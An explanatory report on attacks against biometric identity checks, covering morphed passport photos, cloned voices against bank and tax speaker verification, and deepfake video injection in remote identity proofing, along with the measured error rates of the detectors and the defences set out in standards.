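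Ngan and Grother leave the threshold to each organisation. An office that expects few morphs can set it high enough that its staff can investigate every flag. At an automated border gate, morph detection adds its own false rejections to those of face recognition. Ngan and Grother say the operator can loosen the face matcher to keep the queue moving, but warn that this may let in more ordinary impostors. A remote enrolment service can choose a low threshold and send everyone it flags to an office, if one is within reach.

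### How well trained examiners do

The person who does the second check often detects morphs little better than chance. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested professionals from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees whose job is checking identities. The researchers made high-quality morphs from photographs of people who resembled each other and retouched many of them by hand. In one experiment, 469 professionals judged 400 pairs, each a suspect photograph next to a trusted one. In the other, 410 of them judged 180 photographs with no trusted photograph for comparison.

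Godage and colleagues scored each observer by averaging the share of morphs they caught and the share of genuine photographs they accepted, so guessing gives 50%. The professionals' mean score was 64.1% with a trusted photograph and 59.0% without one.

| Line of work | With a trusted photograph | Photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
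| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students, for comparison | 56.9% | Not tested |

Individual scores varied widely around these averages. With a trusted photograph, scores ranged from under 20% to 99.5%, and about a quarter of the case handlers, who decide on passport and visa applications, scored below 50%. On digital images, the average observer missed 39% of morphs and flagged 37% of genuine photographs as morphs.

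Examiners would probably do worse in real conditions. Almost half of the paired photographs in the test were morphs, and the observers knew to look for them. At the 2022 conference, Una Kelly suggested that examiners who expected only a tiny fraction of morphs would probably make more errors. Godage and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have tried harder than usual because they knew it was a test, and others less hard because no real case depended on it.

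Years of training in face comparison or document examination made no clear difference, perhaps because such courses rarely spend much time on morphs. Practice on morphs did seem to help. In a sample of observers, accuracy rose from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last. But the test showed participants their running scores, and border guards get no such feedback on the morphs they miss. *The iMARS Project* (Ong-de Jong, 2025), a presentation from the Dutch interior ministry, reports that dedicated training reduces errors significantly but gives no figures. A short warning helps much less. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde found that untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of 50/50 blends as the person in front of them, and telling them about morphs improved that by only about 10%. Robertson recommends giving front-line jobs to people with a natural talent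 for matching unfamiliar faces.

Godage and colleagues ran software on the same images. One program that compares two photographs missed no morphs and flagged only about 4% of genuine digital photographs, but another rejected every photograph. The first program's result is based on only about 48 photographs of each kind, and NIST has found nothing so reliable in larger tests. Given a single digital photograph, the more balanced of two programs scored 70%, while people scored 58%. Software is the better first filter, but examiners have the advantage that they can ask for more evidence.

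### Keeping morphs out of documents

Ngan and Grother's first recommendation is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. In an attended live enrolment, the applicant goes to an office and staff take the picture. Where distance makes that hard, vetted photographers in town halls or post offices can take it and send it straight to the issuing agency. Unattended photo booths and secure phone apps can also work, but Ngan and Grother trust them less. A booth must protect its images cryptographically and detect fakes, such as a morph held up to its camera on a tablet. Ong-de Jong is stricter and advises against enrolment by phone until the technology is mature.

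Detection comes next, for photographs that a trusted process did not produce. Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport office combine several checks on each application:

- a search for the photograph among all past applicants
- a comparison with the same applicant's earlier passport photographs
- a single-photograph morph detector
- a two-photograph detector that uses those earlier photographs as the reference

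The search can use face recognition that many offices already have. A first-time applicant should match nobody, so a high score suggests that the photograph contains an accomplice's face. In a renewal, an honest applicant strongly matches their own earlier pictures, while a morph matches them less well and may also match a second person. NIST has found the search particularly promising for renewals.

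If a check flags a photograph, an investigator looks for visible traces of morphing and for permanent features, such as scars, moles or the shape of an ear, that appear in one picture and not the other. At a border, the officer can also take a new, high-quality photograph. For an honest traveller, Ngan and Grother expect the new photograph to match the passport better than the hurried gate photograph did, and the two photographs taken that day to match each other best. If the new photograph's similarity to the passport is still far below normal for one person, and the passport is much less than ten years old, ageing is a poor explanation and a morph becomes likely. Fingerprints or iris images in the passport chip offer a stronger test, because officials usually collect them in person.

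When a document application looks suspicious, the office should reject it, keep the evidence and require a new photograph from a trusted source. This delays an honest applicant by a day, which is tolerable even when thousands of applications are wrongly flagged.

Germany now requires live or otherwise secure capture for its identity documents. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that the state printer's capture devices were in about 5,500 locations. But about half of the pictures in August 2025 reached the offices by digital camera, scan or cloud service, and Germany permits cloud delivery only under set conditions. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) lists Norway and Sweden as having already switched to live enrolment, and Finland as working on a system in which photo studios digitally sign the pictures they send to the passport office. Vendors have also reported projects in Denmark,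 Switzerland, Lithuania and Estonia, though these reports don't establish that live capture is legally required there.

A country's rule on photo capture protects only the documents it issues after the rule takes effect. Passports last up to ten years, and an attacker can look for an accomplice from a country that still accepts uploaded or printed photographs. Ngan and Grother suggest that automated gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with secure capture, which would leave more time to examine the rest.

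### A genuine badge in the wrong hands

When an AI developer hires staff, it relies on identity documents issued by others. An applicant could present a passport in an accomplice's name with a morphed photograph. The recruiter would find that the face matches the passport, and the background check would cover the accomplice, whose record is clean. Security staff would then photograph the applicant for a badge, enrol a fingerprint and hand over a hardware key, a device that proves its holder's identity with a secret it never reveals.

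The enrolled templates are now the impostor's, so the door opens for the impostor, and a more accurate matcher would only recognise the impostor more reliably. The key signs each login as designed. Colleagues know the impostor by the accomplice's name, so they don't suspect an unusual request made in that name.

The confirmed cases above involved travellers, and an accomplice who both resembles the applicant and has a suitable work history would be harder to find. But the travellers paid at most 30,000 euros, which would be trivial to anyone trying to steal valuable model weights.

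Unlike a passport office that works by post, a developer can meet a person before issuing anything. Staff can photograph a new hire on the first day and use a two-photograph detector to compare that picture with the passport photograph. At a false detection rate of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag about ten of every 1,000 genuine hires, few enough for staff to ask each of them for a second document with a different photograph. About 28% of morphs would still pass, so a new hire's access to model weights should not depend on this check alone. A developer that hires remotely and sees only a selfie or a video call has no trusted photograph for the comparison.

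## Cloned voices against speaker verification

A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. To use one, an impostor needs only recordings of that person, who may never find out, whereas a morph requires an accomplice who will apply for the passport. Banks, tax offices and benefit agencies in several countries let callers log in by voice, and researchers have measured how often clones get past the same kind of software.

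### What a speaker verifier measures

Speaker verification compares a caller's voice with the enrolled voice of the person the caller claims to be. According to HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice*, callers to the UK tax authority enrol by repeating "my voice is my password" up to five times. In current systems, a neural network converts such recordings into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as the template, which banks usually call a voiceprint. As with faces, developers train the network to keep one person's recordings close together, which here means that their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

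On the next call, the network converts the new recording in the same way, and the software compares the new vector, a, with the enrolled one, b. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors so that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

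This score measures only how much a voice sounds like the enrolled speaker, regardless of whether a person or a computer produced it. Developers of cloning software try to make its output sound as much like the target as possible, so advances in cloning tend to raise the score the verifier relies on. Unlike a master voice, which loosely resembles many people, a clone closely resembles one chosen person.

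*A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) describes tests on a collection of about 1,100 professional voice actors. Clones of people outside the collection wrongly matched one of the actors about as often as those people's real recordings did, which suggests that the matchers treated clone and original alike. At a lenient threshold, a general-purpose verifier also matched 10 of 60 synthetic voices that copied nobody to an actor. These 10 matches typically scored higher than the median for two real recordings of one person, so an operator who saw only the score could not have told them from real matches.

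### How many clones got through

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested clones of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. Three cloning systems each received 20 minutes of genuine speech from every speaker and produced 20 minutes of imitation per speaker. The verifier used a strict threshold, with a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%.

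| Source of the speech | Average similarity to the speaker | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning system A | 0.558 | 43.1% |
| Cloning system B | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Cloning system C | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| The real speaker | Typically 0.6 to 0.8 | Not reported |

Even the least successful system's clones were accepted more than 4,000 times as often as a stranger's voice. Acceptance rose with similarity, as one would expect if only similarity matters. A stricter threshold would be a poor remedy, because the best clones' scores overlap with those of genuine callers. A threshold of 0.68 might stop about half of system C's clones, but it would also reject many genuine callers.

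The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the experiment, as described, used a model that Hong and colleagues trained themselves. The model's design is public and widely used, so the result is a fair warning about the method. It does not establish how often a clone would get into an account at a particular bank, whose software may be better or worse and may not rely on voice alone. The paper also does not report how many genuine speakers the 0.01% threshold rejected.

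*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer cloning methods need only a few seconds of speech, so the 20 minutes would not be much of an obstacle.

### A second program to detect synthetic speech

Since the verifier cannot distinguish a good clone from its target, operators can add a detector, a program that estimates whether a recording contains real or synthetic speech. Developers train it on labelled examples of both. It gives each recording a score, with higher scores meaning the speech is more likely to be genuine. The detector does not need the speaker's claimed identity, so it can also screen calls from people who have not enrolled.

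In the simplest combination, the verifier and the detector each have their own threshold, and the caller must pass both. Other systems merge the two scores into one. One team in the ASVspoof 5 competition took the lower of the two, so that a high score from one program could not make up for a low score from the other. Another raised the detector's score to the thousandth power and multiplied the result by the verifier's score. If the detector's scores run from 0 to 1, a recording with 0.9999 keeps about 90% of its verifier score, while a recording with 0.99 keeps almost none, so a slight sign of synthesis is enough to reject the caller. A single network can also be trained to do both jobs, but the top teams in the competition all merged separate programs.

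If a speaker verifier and a clone detector make independent errors, the share of clones that pass both is the product of their acceptance rates. The best of the five detectors that Hong and colleagues tested had an EER of 0.83%. At that setting, the detector and the verifier together would accept about 0.7% of system C's clones, compared with 82.7% for the verifier alone.

But that detector had been trained on speech from the same three cloning systems. When Hong and colleagues tested it on speech from eight systems that were not in its training data, its EER rose to 24.84%. If clones from unfamiliar systems got past the verifier as often as system C's did, about a fifth would pass both checks, and the detector would also reject a quarter of genuine callers.

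The unfamiliar test set had only 157 real recordings and 169 synthetic ones, about 21 from each system. The reported rate corresponds to about 42 accepted fakes and 39 rejected genuine recordings. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 31%, which is still at least 20 times the original rate. A larger concern is that the synthetic recordings may not have been typical. Most came from systems that were closed or available only as demonstrations, and developers probably choose their best output for a demonstration.

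Hong and colleagues also tested other factors that might confuse the detector. Two sets of English recordings raised the EER of the Mandarin-trained detector only to 3.48% and 4.59%, so a change of language explains little of the rise. Background noise raised it to 16.24%, but adding noise to the training examples reduced that to 2.55%. Audio compression made almost no difference, which Hong and colleagues take as a good sign for phone banking, but they tested music-quality formats, which preserve far more of the sound than a phone call does.

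### What happened in an open competition

A larger test comes from ASVspoof, a series of competitions in which researchers build detectors and the organisers attack them. The organisers describe the fifth round, held in 2024, in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025). Earlier rounds drew on about 100 speakers recorded in a studio, while this one drew on about 2,000 volunteers who had read audiobooks aloud at home. Contributors of fake speech could tune it against stand-in detectors before submitting it. The final test used 16 kinds of attack that no team had trained on. Seven were adversarial, meaning the attackers had altered the fake speech to mislead the detector, the verifier or both.

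The organisers scored the 53 teams mainly by a detection cost function, because the EER treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious and assumes a threshold that nobody could choose in advance. For a detector alone, the cost is:

DCF = β × miss rate + false acceptance rate

A miss here is a genuine recording that the detector rejects, whereas in morph detection a miss is a fake that gets through. False acceptance is a fake that the detector lets through. The weight β depends on how much each mistake costs and how common fakes are:

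β = (cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false acceptance) × (share of genuine calls ÷ share of fake calls)

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) sets the penalty for a miss, meaning the rejection of a genuine caller, at 1 and the penalty for accepting a fake at 10, and it assumes that 5% of calls are fake. In 100 calls, rejecting all 95 genuine ones would give a total penalty of 95, and accepting all five fakes would give 50. The ratio of these totals, β, is 1.90, so the miss rate counts almost twice as much as the false acceptance rate, even though a single false acceptance carries ten times the penalty of a single miss.

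A detector that accepts everything scores 1, so a useful one must score lower. To score a verifier and detector together, the organisers added a term for accepting ordinary strangers. They weighted rejected genuine callers at 1.58, accepted strangers at 0.16 and accepted fakes at 0.84. The scores below assume the best possible threshold for each entry. Some teams could train only on speech the rules specified, while others could also use outside data and large speech models that companies had already trained.

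| Task | Measure | Best baseline | Best entry, specified data only | Best entry, outside data allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | EER | 29.12% | 8.61% | 2.59% |
| Detector alone | Cost | 0.711 | 0.244 | 0.075 |
| Verifier and detector | Cost | 0.574 | 0.281 | 0.076 |

The baselines were detectors that had done well in earlier rounds. When the organisers combined one of them with their verifier, the detection cost fell only from 0.687 to 0.681. A bank that bought a good detector in 2021 could therefore have had almost no protection against the attacks of 2024.

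Adversarial changes and compression by neural networks made detection harder for most teams. Neural compression can leave traces in genuine speech like those in fakes. Narrow-band audio, the kind phone lines carry, was the next most difficult. Among teams restricted to the specified data, even the best entry had a detection cost of 0.35 on recordings with neural compression. Those teams also struggled most with a speech synthesis method many years old, so a detector that handles the newest fakes may still miss old ones. With outside data, the old method was easy to detect, and the hardest attack was a cloning model that anyone could download.

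The leading detectors generally did much worse on other recordings. Four of the five leading teams that had used outside data ran their detectors on five other collections. Wang and colleagues report EERs between 3.3% and 4.4% on the competition's own recordings, but above 10% in 19 of the 20 results on the other collections, with a worst result of 26.6%. In a separate experiment, they trained one detector on various mixtures of old and new competition data and tested it on 14 collections. Even with the best mixture, its average EER was 11%.

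These results are for detectors and clones from 2024, and both have since advanced. But as with morphs, the attacker can choose the software, and Wang and colleagues warn that a detector only a few months old may fail against newer technology.

### The right threshold for a targeted attack

A fake share of 5% might be reasonable for a busy public phone line, but it is too low for an account that an attacker has targeted. If the attacker makes as many calls in a customer's name as the customer does, half the calls are fake. With the same costs, β is 1/10 × 0.5/0.5, or 0.10, which is one-nineteenth of its earlier value.

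The change in β moves the threshold that has the lowest expected cost. Ideally, a detector's score is a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the recording would be if the speech were genuine than if it were fake. That threshold is then −ln β. At a β of 1.90 it is −0.64, so the detector should accept a recording even if it fits fake speech up to 1.9 times better than genuine speech. At a β of 0.10 it is 2.30, so the recording must fit genuine speech at least ten times better than fake speech. Both thresholds accept a caller who is at least 91% likely to be genuine. They differ because 95% of callers are assumed to be genuine in the first case and 50% in the second.

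For example, a hypothetical lenient setting might reject 1% of genuine callers and accept 10% of fakes, while a strict one might reject 10% of genuine callers and accept 1% of fakes.

| Setting | Cost if 5% of calls are fake (β = 1.90) | Cost if half are fake (β = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| Strict | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| Accept everyone | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Reject everyone | 1.900 | 0.100 |

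In a targeted attack, the lenient setting costs slightly more than turning off voice login. A detector at its EER setting costs 1.1 times the EER when β is 0.10, which is less than the cost of rejecting everyone only if the EER is below about 9%. On unfamiliar recordings, only one of the 20 competition results had an EER that low. A stricter threshold might make some of the other detectors better than rejecting everyone, but it would also reject more genuine callers.

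β can be this small even when an operator expects few attacks. Suppose people can authorise the copying of model weights by phone, one such call in 1,000 is fake, and accepting a fake call would do 10,000 times the harm of delaying a genuine request. Then β is 1/10,000 × 999, which is again about 0.10.

Choosing the right threshold also requires scores on the scale the formula assumes. The winning entry among detectors with outside data had a cost of 0.075 at its ideal threshold and 1.0 at the preset threshold of −0.64. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, so every recording scored above the preset threshold and the detector accepted every fake. At a threshold of 2.30, it would have rejected every genuine caller. A simple mathematical conversion of the scores fixed most of the problem, but an operator has to know to apply it. Another team converted its scores, and its cost was 0.094 at the ideal threshold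 and 0.138 at the preset one.

### The case for keeping voice login

Operators who keep voice login argue that the voice is only one of several signals. Wells Fargo told KQED (*Why does my bank want my voice to login*) that a customer's voice alone does not give access to an account and that the bank combines it with other checks. *NAB using voice biometrics to verify customers* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) describes a National Australia Bank system that also checks the caller's device, location and speech pattern. A cloned voice does not help an attacker who calls from an unknown phone in the wrong country, provided the bank acts on the mismatch.

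Defenders also point out that callers who do not enrol usually answer security questions, and fraudsters can steal or guess the answers. HSBC UK (2021) credited its voice system, which then had 2.8 million active users, with preventing £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. It also said that the rate of attempted telephone fraud had fallen by half. The £249 million is the bank's own figure, from before cloning was cheap and convincing, but it is good evidence that voice login stops fraudsters who call with their own voices and a stolen date of birth. Going back to questions alone could let some of them in again.

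Confidence in the software itself is harder to justify. In Schwab's *AI Voice Cloning*, a manager at the US brokerage says that clones can trick the human ear but that large organisations' tools are harder to fool, because they analyse discrete features of speech. Hong and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for a standard verifier, though they did not test Schwab's tools.

An attacker with a cloned voice does not need to copy the stored voiceprint, because the verification system makes a matching vector from the cloned speech. HMRC's notice tells customers that voice prints "cannot be replicated or stolen", and Fidelity, a US investment firm, also says that its voice prints cannot be duplicated. Both may be right about the stored voiceprint, which Fidelity encrypts and which works only in its own system, but protecting it does not prevent an attack with a cloned voice.

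Two journalists have used cloned voices to get past speaker verification on their own accounts. IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023) describes how a Vice reporter got into a Lloyds Bank account with a free synthetic recording. The AI Incident Database records that a Guardian journalist did the same with Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service, using only the cloned voice and a customer reference number. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that criminals have also used generated voices to get into financial accounts. It is hard to say how often this happens, because a bank that accepts a clone as its customer has no record of an attack until the customer complains.

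### Who still accepts a voice

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. NIST's guidelines do not allow voice as a biometric for logging in to US government systems. Yet organizations have only partly moved away from voice login.

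Amazon has made the clearest withdrawal from voice verification. It launched a voice login service for call centres in 2021, stopped accepting new customers in May 2025 and set May 2026 as the end of support. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a fraud consultant, Simon Marchand, who blamed a lack of expertise and investment rather than cloning. Amazon recommended Pindrop, whose product also recognises voices but adds liveness detection and other checks. Customers could move their enrolled voiceprints to it.

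Many banks and investment firms still offer voice login. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* and its sister brand Halifax's *Voice ID* both invite customers to enrol, and Halifax callers can check balances and move money through an automated service. HSBC's *Voice ID* describes voice as a replacement for the telephone security number. In the United States, PLANADVISER lists TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower among retirement firms that use voice to verify identity. Vanguard also offers voice verification but requires one-time security codes, which is closer to the layered defence that supporters of voice login describe.

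HMRC's *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025) reports that the agency extended voice login to five more groups of callers between July and November 2025, covering income tax, child benefit, national insurance and tax debts. Customers who enrol no longer answer security questions at the start of a call. HMRC says that its fraud detection will stop anyone who copies a customer's voice, but does not explain how.

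In Australia, Centrelink still enrols callers in voice biometrics, and Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution* lists not needing PINs or security questions as a benefit. New Zealand's tax department requires voice login for some of its self-service options, according to Inland Revenue's *Verifying your identity*. ACC, the country's accident insurer, makes voice verification optional and links the voiceprint to the customer's phone number, according to its *Voice verification and your privacy*. That link would help against cloned voices if ACC checks that the call comes from that number.

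The Australian Taxation Office was also still enrolling callers in January 2026. Its *Privacy notice* (2026) says it identifies people at enrolment by details including a tax file number or business number and a date of birth. If those details are enough, an impostor who has them could enrol their own voice in the victim's name and would not need a clone.

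## Deepfake video in remote identity checks

An operator has to establish who a person is before enrolling their voice or face or issuing them a key. This step, called identity proofing, is increasingly done remotely, with software comparing a selfie or short video with a photo of an identity document. An impostor can now submit a deepfake, a generated or altered video that shows someone else's face, and the software may accept the impostor as the document's owner.

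### What each step establishes

SP 800-63A-4 (Temoshok et al.), a volume of NIST's 2025 guidelines, divides identity proofing into three tasks. The service must single out one person, confirm that the documents and personal details are genuine, and confirm that they belong to the applicant.

The document photograph serves the second task. Software looks for the expected layout, security features and signs of tampering, and the service checks the name and number with the issuer or another reliable source. A pass shows that the person exists and that the picture resembles a genuine document. It assumes that a physical document was in front of the camera and that the issuer printed the right face on it. The second assumption is false if the portrait is a morph. The digital signature in a passport chip is better evidence, because altering the signed data invalidates the signature. But a stolen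 passport also has a valid signature, so the service still has to link the document to the applicant.

The selfie is meant to link the applicant to the document. A liveness detector checks whether the picture shows a live person, and a face matcher checks whether that person resembles the one on the document. Liveness detection depends on the picture having come from a camera, and face matching depends on both pictures being genuine. Like a speaker verifier, the matcher scores only resemblance, so a good deepfake of the document's owner should score well.

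Some services add a human reviewer, who talks to the applicant by video or looks at the recordings later. The reviewer can ask questions and notice odd behaviour, but sees the same pictures as the software. As the morph tests showed, even professionals often misjudge strangers' faces.

These steps back each other up less than they seem to. An impostor who presents a forged document with their own photograph on it passes liveness detection and the face match using their real face, so only the document check can stop them.

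### How liveness detection works

Passive liveness software checks an ordinary picture or video for traces of a fake, such as the texture of paper or the pixel pattern of a screen, and requires no action from the user. Active systems prompt the user to turn their head, blink or move closer, and check that the response matches the prompt. Some products also measure physical properties that a flat picture lacks. A depth sensor can record the shape of the face, or the phone's screen can flash colours while the software checks how the skin reflects them.

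Testers report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes the detector accepts, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects. Neither means much alone, since a detector that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero.

NIST's first evaluation, in 2023, covered 82 passive programs and nine types of attack. NIST measured how many fakes each program accepted when set to reject 1% of genuine users, and how many genuine users it rejected when set to accept 1% of fakes. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, ten developers each came first in at least one category, and combining several programs gave better results than using one. A program's result on one type of attack was therefore a poor guide to its results on the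 others.

### The newest government tests

The most recent detailed results come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested each step of a remote check separately. DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal for every measure.

| Step | Systems tested | Met every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | 7 | 1 |
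| Face match between selfie and document | 16 | 10 |
| Passive liveness detection | 12 | 1 |
| Active liveness detection | 6 | 1 |

The face match was the strongest step, though three of the 16 systems rejected more than half of genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that on the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the victim. A thief with several stolen documents can exploit this by using the one whose photo looks most like them. Still, at that ratio, a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would accept only about one in 900 demographically similar impostors.

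The document check did much worse. A DHS investigations laboratory helped supply the forgeries, and five of the seven systems accepted too many of them. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one system rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

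Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported in March 2026 that liveness detection varied just as widely. The one passive system that met every threshold accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, in 2.3 seconds. The active system that met every threshold accepted 3.3% of fakes, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every fake but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

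The best systems are therefore good, but a buyer who picks at random probably won't get a good one. Even the best passive system needs a limit on attempts, because an attacker with a 1.7% chance per attempt would succeed about 8% of the time given five independent attempts.

All these liveness scores come from tests in which someone showed a fake to a real camera. Phase 3 of RIVR covered high-resolution photographs, displays and face masks, among other techniques, according to *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* (Intelligence Community News). Kimery (2026) reported in September, in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, that DHS was extending the programme to target deepfakes and AI-generated documents explicitly.

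### Why injection is a separate problem

An injected video never passes through the camera, so it lacks most of the traces that a liveness detector looks for. The remaining clues are flaws in the generated video, and better generators produce fewer of them. A low APCER against masks and printed photographs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch injected video.

Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that liveness detection makes an attacker's job harder, since an injected video has to look alive as well as reach the server, but they judge this protection insufficient. They consider every type of remote proofing vulnerable in some way, including a live video session with an agent. DHS, which holds immigration interviews by video, has the same worry. Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams* quotes the department's warning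 that widely used meeting platforms let a user substitute a virtual camera (software that the computer treats as a camera) without the other participants noticing.

The defences differ in what a pass proves.

| Defence | What a pass shows | What it leaves open | Status in SP 800-63A-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera signs its images | The images came unaltered from a known camera | What was in front of the lens | Recommended, or attestation instead |
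| Device attestation, in which the phone's hardware vouches for its software | The phone runs approved, unmodified software | What was in front of the lens, and flaws in the phone's own protections | Recommended, or signing instead |
| Detection of virtual cameras and modified devices | The source behaves like an ordinary camera | Fakes that behave convincingly | Required in some form |
| Analysis of the video for signs of forgery | The software found no trace that it recognises | Generators that leave unfamiliar traces | Required |

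Signed images offer the strongest evidence that a video stream came from the camera. But a camera will also sign a picture of a printed photograph, so the service still needs liveness detection to check that a live person is in front of the camera. The signature in turn supports liveness detection, which assumes that the stream did not bypass the camera.

A service that accepts applicants through a web page on any laptop usually can't get a signature from the camera or a hardware attestation, so it has to infer from indirect signs whether the camera is real.

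In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) measured how well that inference works. Their detector uses the camera's responses to requests from the web page, not the picture. They trained and tested it on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 sessions with virtual cameras, holding out a fifth of the data for the final test.

| Virtual cameras accepted | Genuine users rejected |
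|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

At the strict settings, the detector is useless as a gate. The last row is also statistically fragile, because a fifth of 2,812 is about 560 attack sessions, and 0.1% of those is less than one. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues suggest using the lenient setting and leaving the remaining fakes to other checks. They say more training data noticeably improved the results. Their detector covers only virtual cameras, and they acknowledge that a skilled attacker could fake the responses it relies on.

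### What NIST requires and what a certificate covers

Besides the measures in the table, Temoshok and colleagues require a service to send all data over authenticated, protected channels. They also require trained agents for live video sessions. The agents must watch for signs such as delay, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone, and make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between their face and the camera. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists injected video as a separate threat and recommends combining active and passive liveness detection against it.

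NIST requires a remote service to accept fewer than 7% of the fakes that impostors present to the sensor and at most 10% of forged documents, but it sets no such limit for injected or generated video. For those, the service must test its forgery detector on available examples, document how many it missed, and give the figures on request to the organisations that rely on the service. A service could miss half of the forgeries and still comply, so those organisations need to ask for the figures.

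Certification is catching up. The Kantara Initiative published updated criteria for identity proofing in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, certificates issued against the previous revision remain valid, and holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch. A service that passed the old assessment early in 2026 could therefore hold a valid certificate into 2029 without any assessor having examined its defences against injection. Customers should check which revision a certificate was issued against.

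Laboratories can also test a product directly against CEN/TS 18099, a European specification for injection detection and the starting point for an international standard. *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics' biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* (Biometric Update) reports that Oz Forensics' products blocked every injected fake and rejected no genuine users on the web, iOS or Android. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia PS blocked every attack in October and that few face-recognition companies have confirmed compliance.

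Perfect scores are encouraging, but how much they show depends on how many attacks the laboratory tried. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The larger uncertainty is about attack methods nobody has tried yet. The ASVspoof voice detectors did much worse on unfamiliar recordings, and injection detectors probably have a similar weakness.

### What stricter checks cost

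Every added check rejects some genuine applicants. Suppose the document check rejects 10% of them and the face match rejects 1%, which are NIST's limits, and liveness detection rejects 5%, the DHS threshold. If the errors are independent, about 15% of genuine applicants fail at least one step on their first try. Adding the virtual camera detector at its lenient setting raises that to about 28%. Many would succeed on a second attempt, but someone has to handle the rest.

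Those failures affect some people more than others. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed 16 blind and low-vision people, 11 of them totally blind, about proving their identity to US government services, and analysed 219 Reddit posts. One interviewee lost access to his Social Security account because every photograph of his identity card failed an automatic quality check. The system gave him no explanation he could use and no other way to prove his identity. Another ran text-recognition software on his photograph to find out whether he had captured the correct side of the card.

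Interviews with 16 people recruited through mailing lists can't show how often blind applicants fail, and two of the 16 reported no problems. The interviews are more useful for showing what people did when they couldn't complete a step alone. Some handed the task, and their personal details, to a sighted relative or even a stranger on a video-assistance service. Others used the telephone, which several found the easiest channel. Impostors would also choose the telephone now that voices can be cloned. A check that blind people can't complete therefore weakens security as well as access.

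NIST's rules deal with this only partly. A biometric system may not perform more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population, but testers must consider only sex, age and skin tone, not disability. Temoshok and colleagues do recommend several routes to approval. At the middle of NIST's three levels of assurance, a service can post a code to an address that it has confirmed with a reliable source, and the applicant can return the code without using a camera. Relatives can intercept the letter, and mail fraud is possible, but a deepfake doesn't help with either. NIST also recommends trusted referees, who are trained staff who can approve applicants who don't fit the standard process.

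Referees also need protection, because an attacker may be able to use the same deepfake on a referee who works by video as on an automated check.

### Proofing in person or at a supervised kiosk

An applicant who goes to an office uses the operator's camera, so an attacker can't inject video without tampering with the operator's equipment. For its highest assurance level, NIST accepts only on-site identity proofing with an agent. The agent may sit in the same room or attend by video through a kiosk that the service controls. The kiosk needs built-in scanners, protection against tampering and regular inspection, and the agent must be able to see everything the applicant does.

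An agent in the room can also feel the document, tilt it under a light and look for glue or putty on a finger. Deepfake video can't be used in person, but the agent may still miss a good forgery, a morphed photo or a look-alike with a stolen passport. On-site proofing therefore works best with the same software that remote services use, running on equipment the operator controls.

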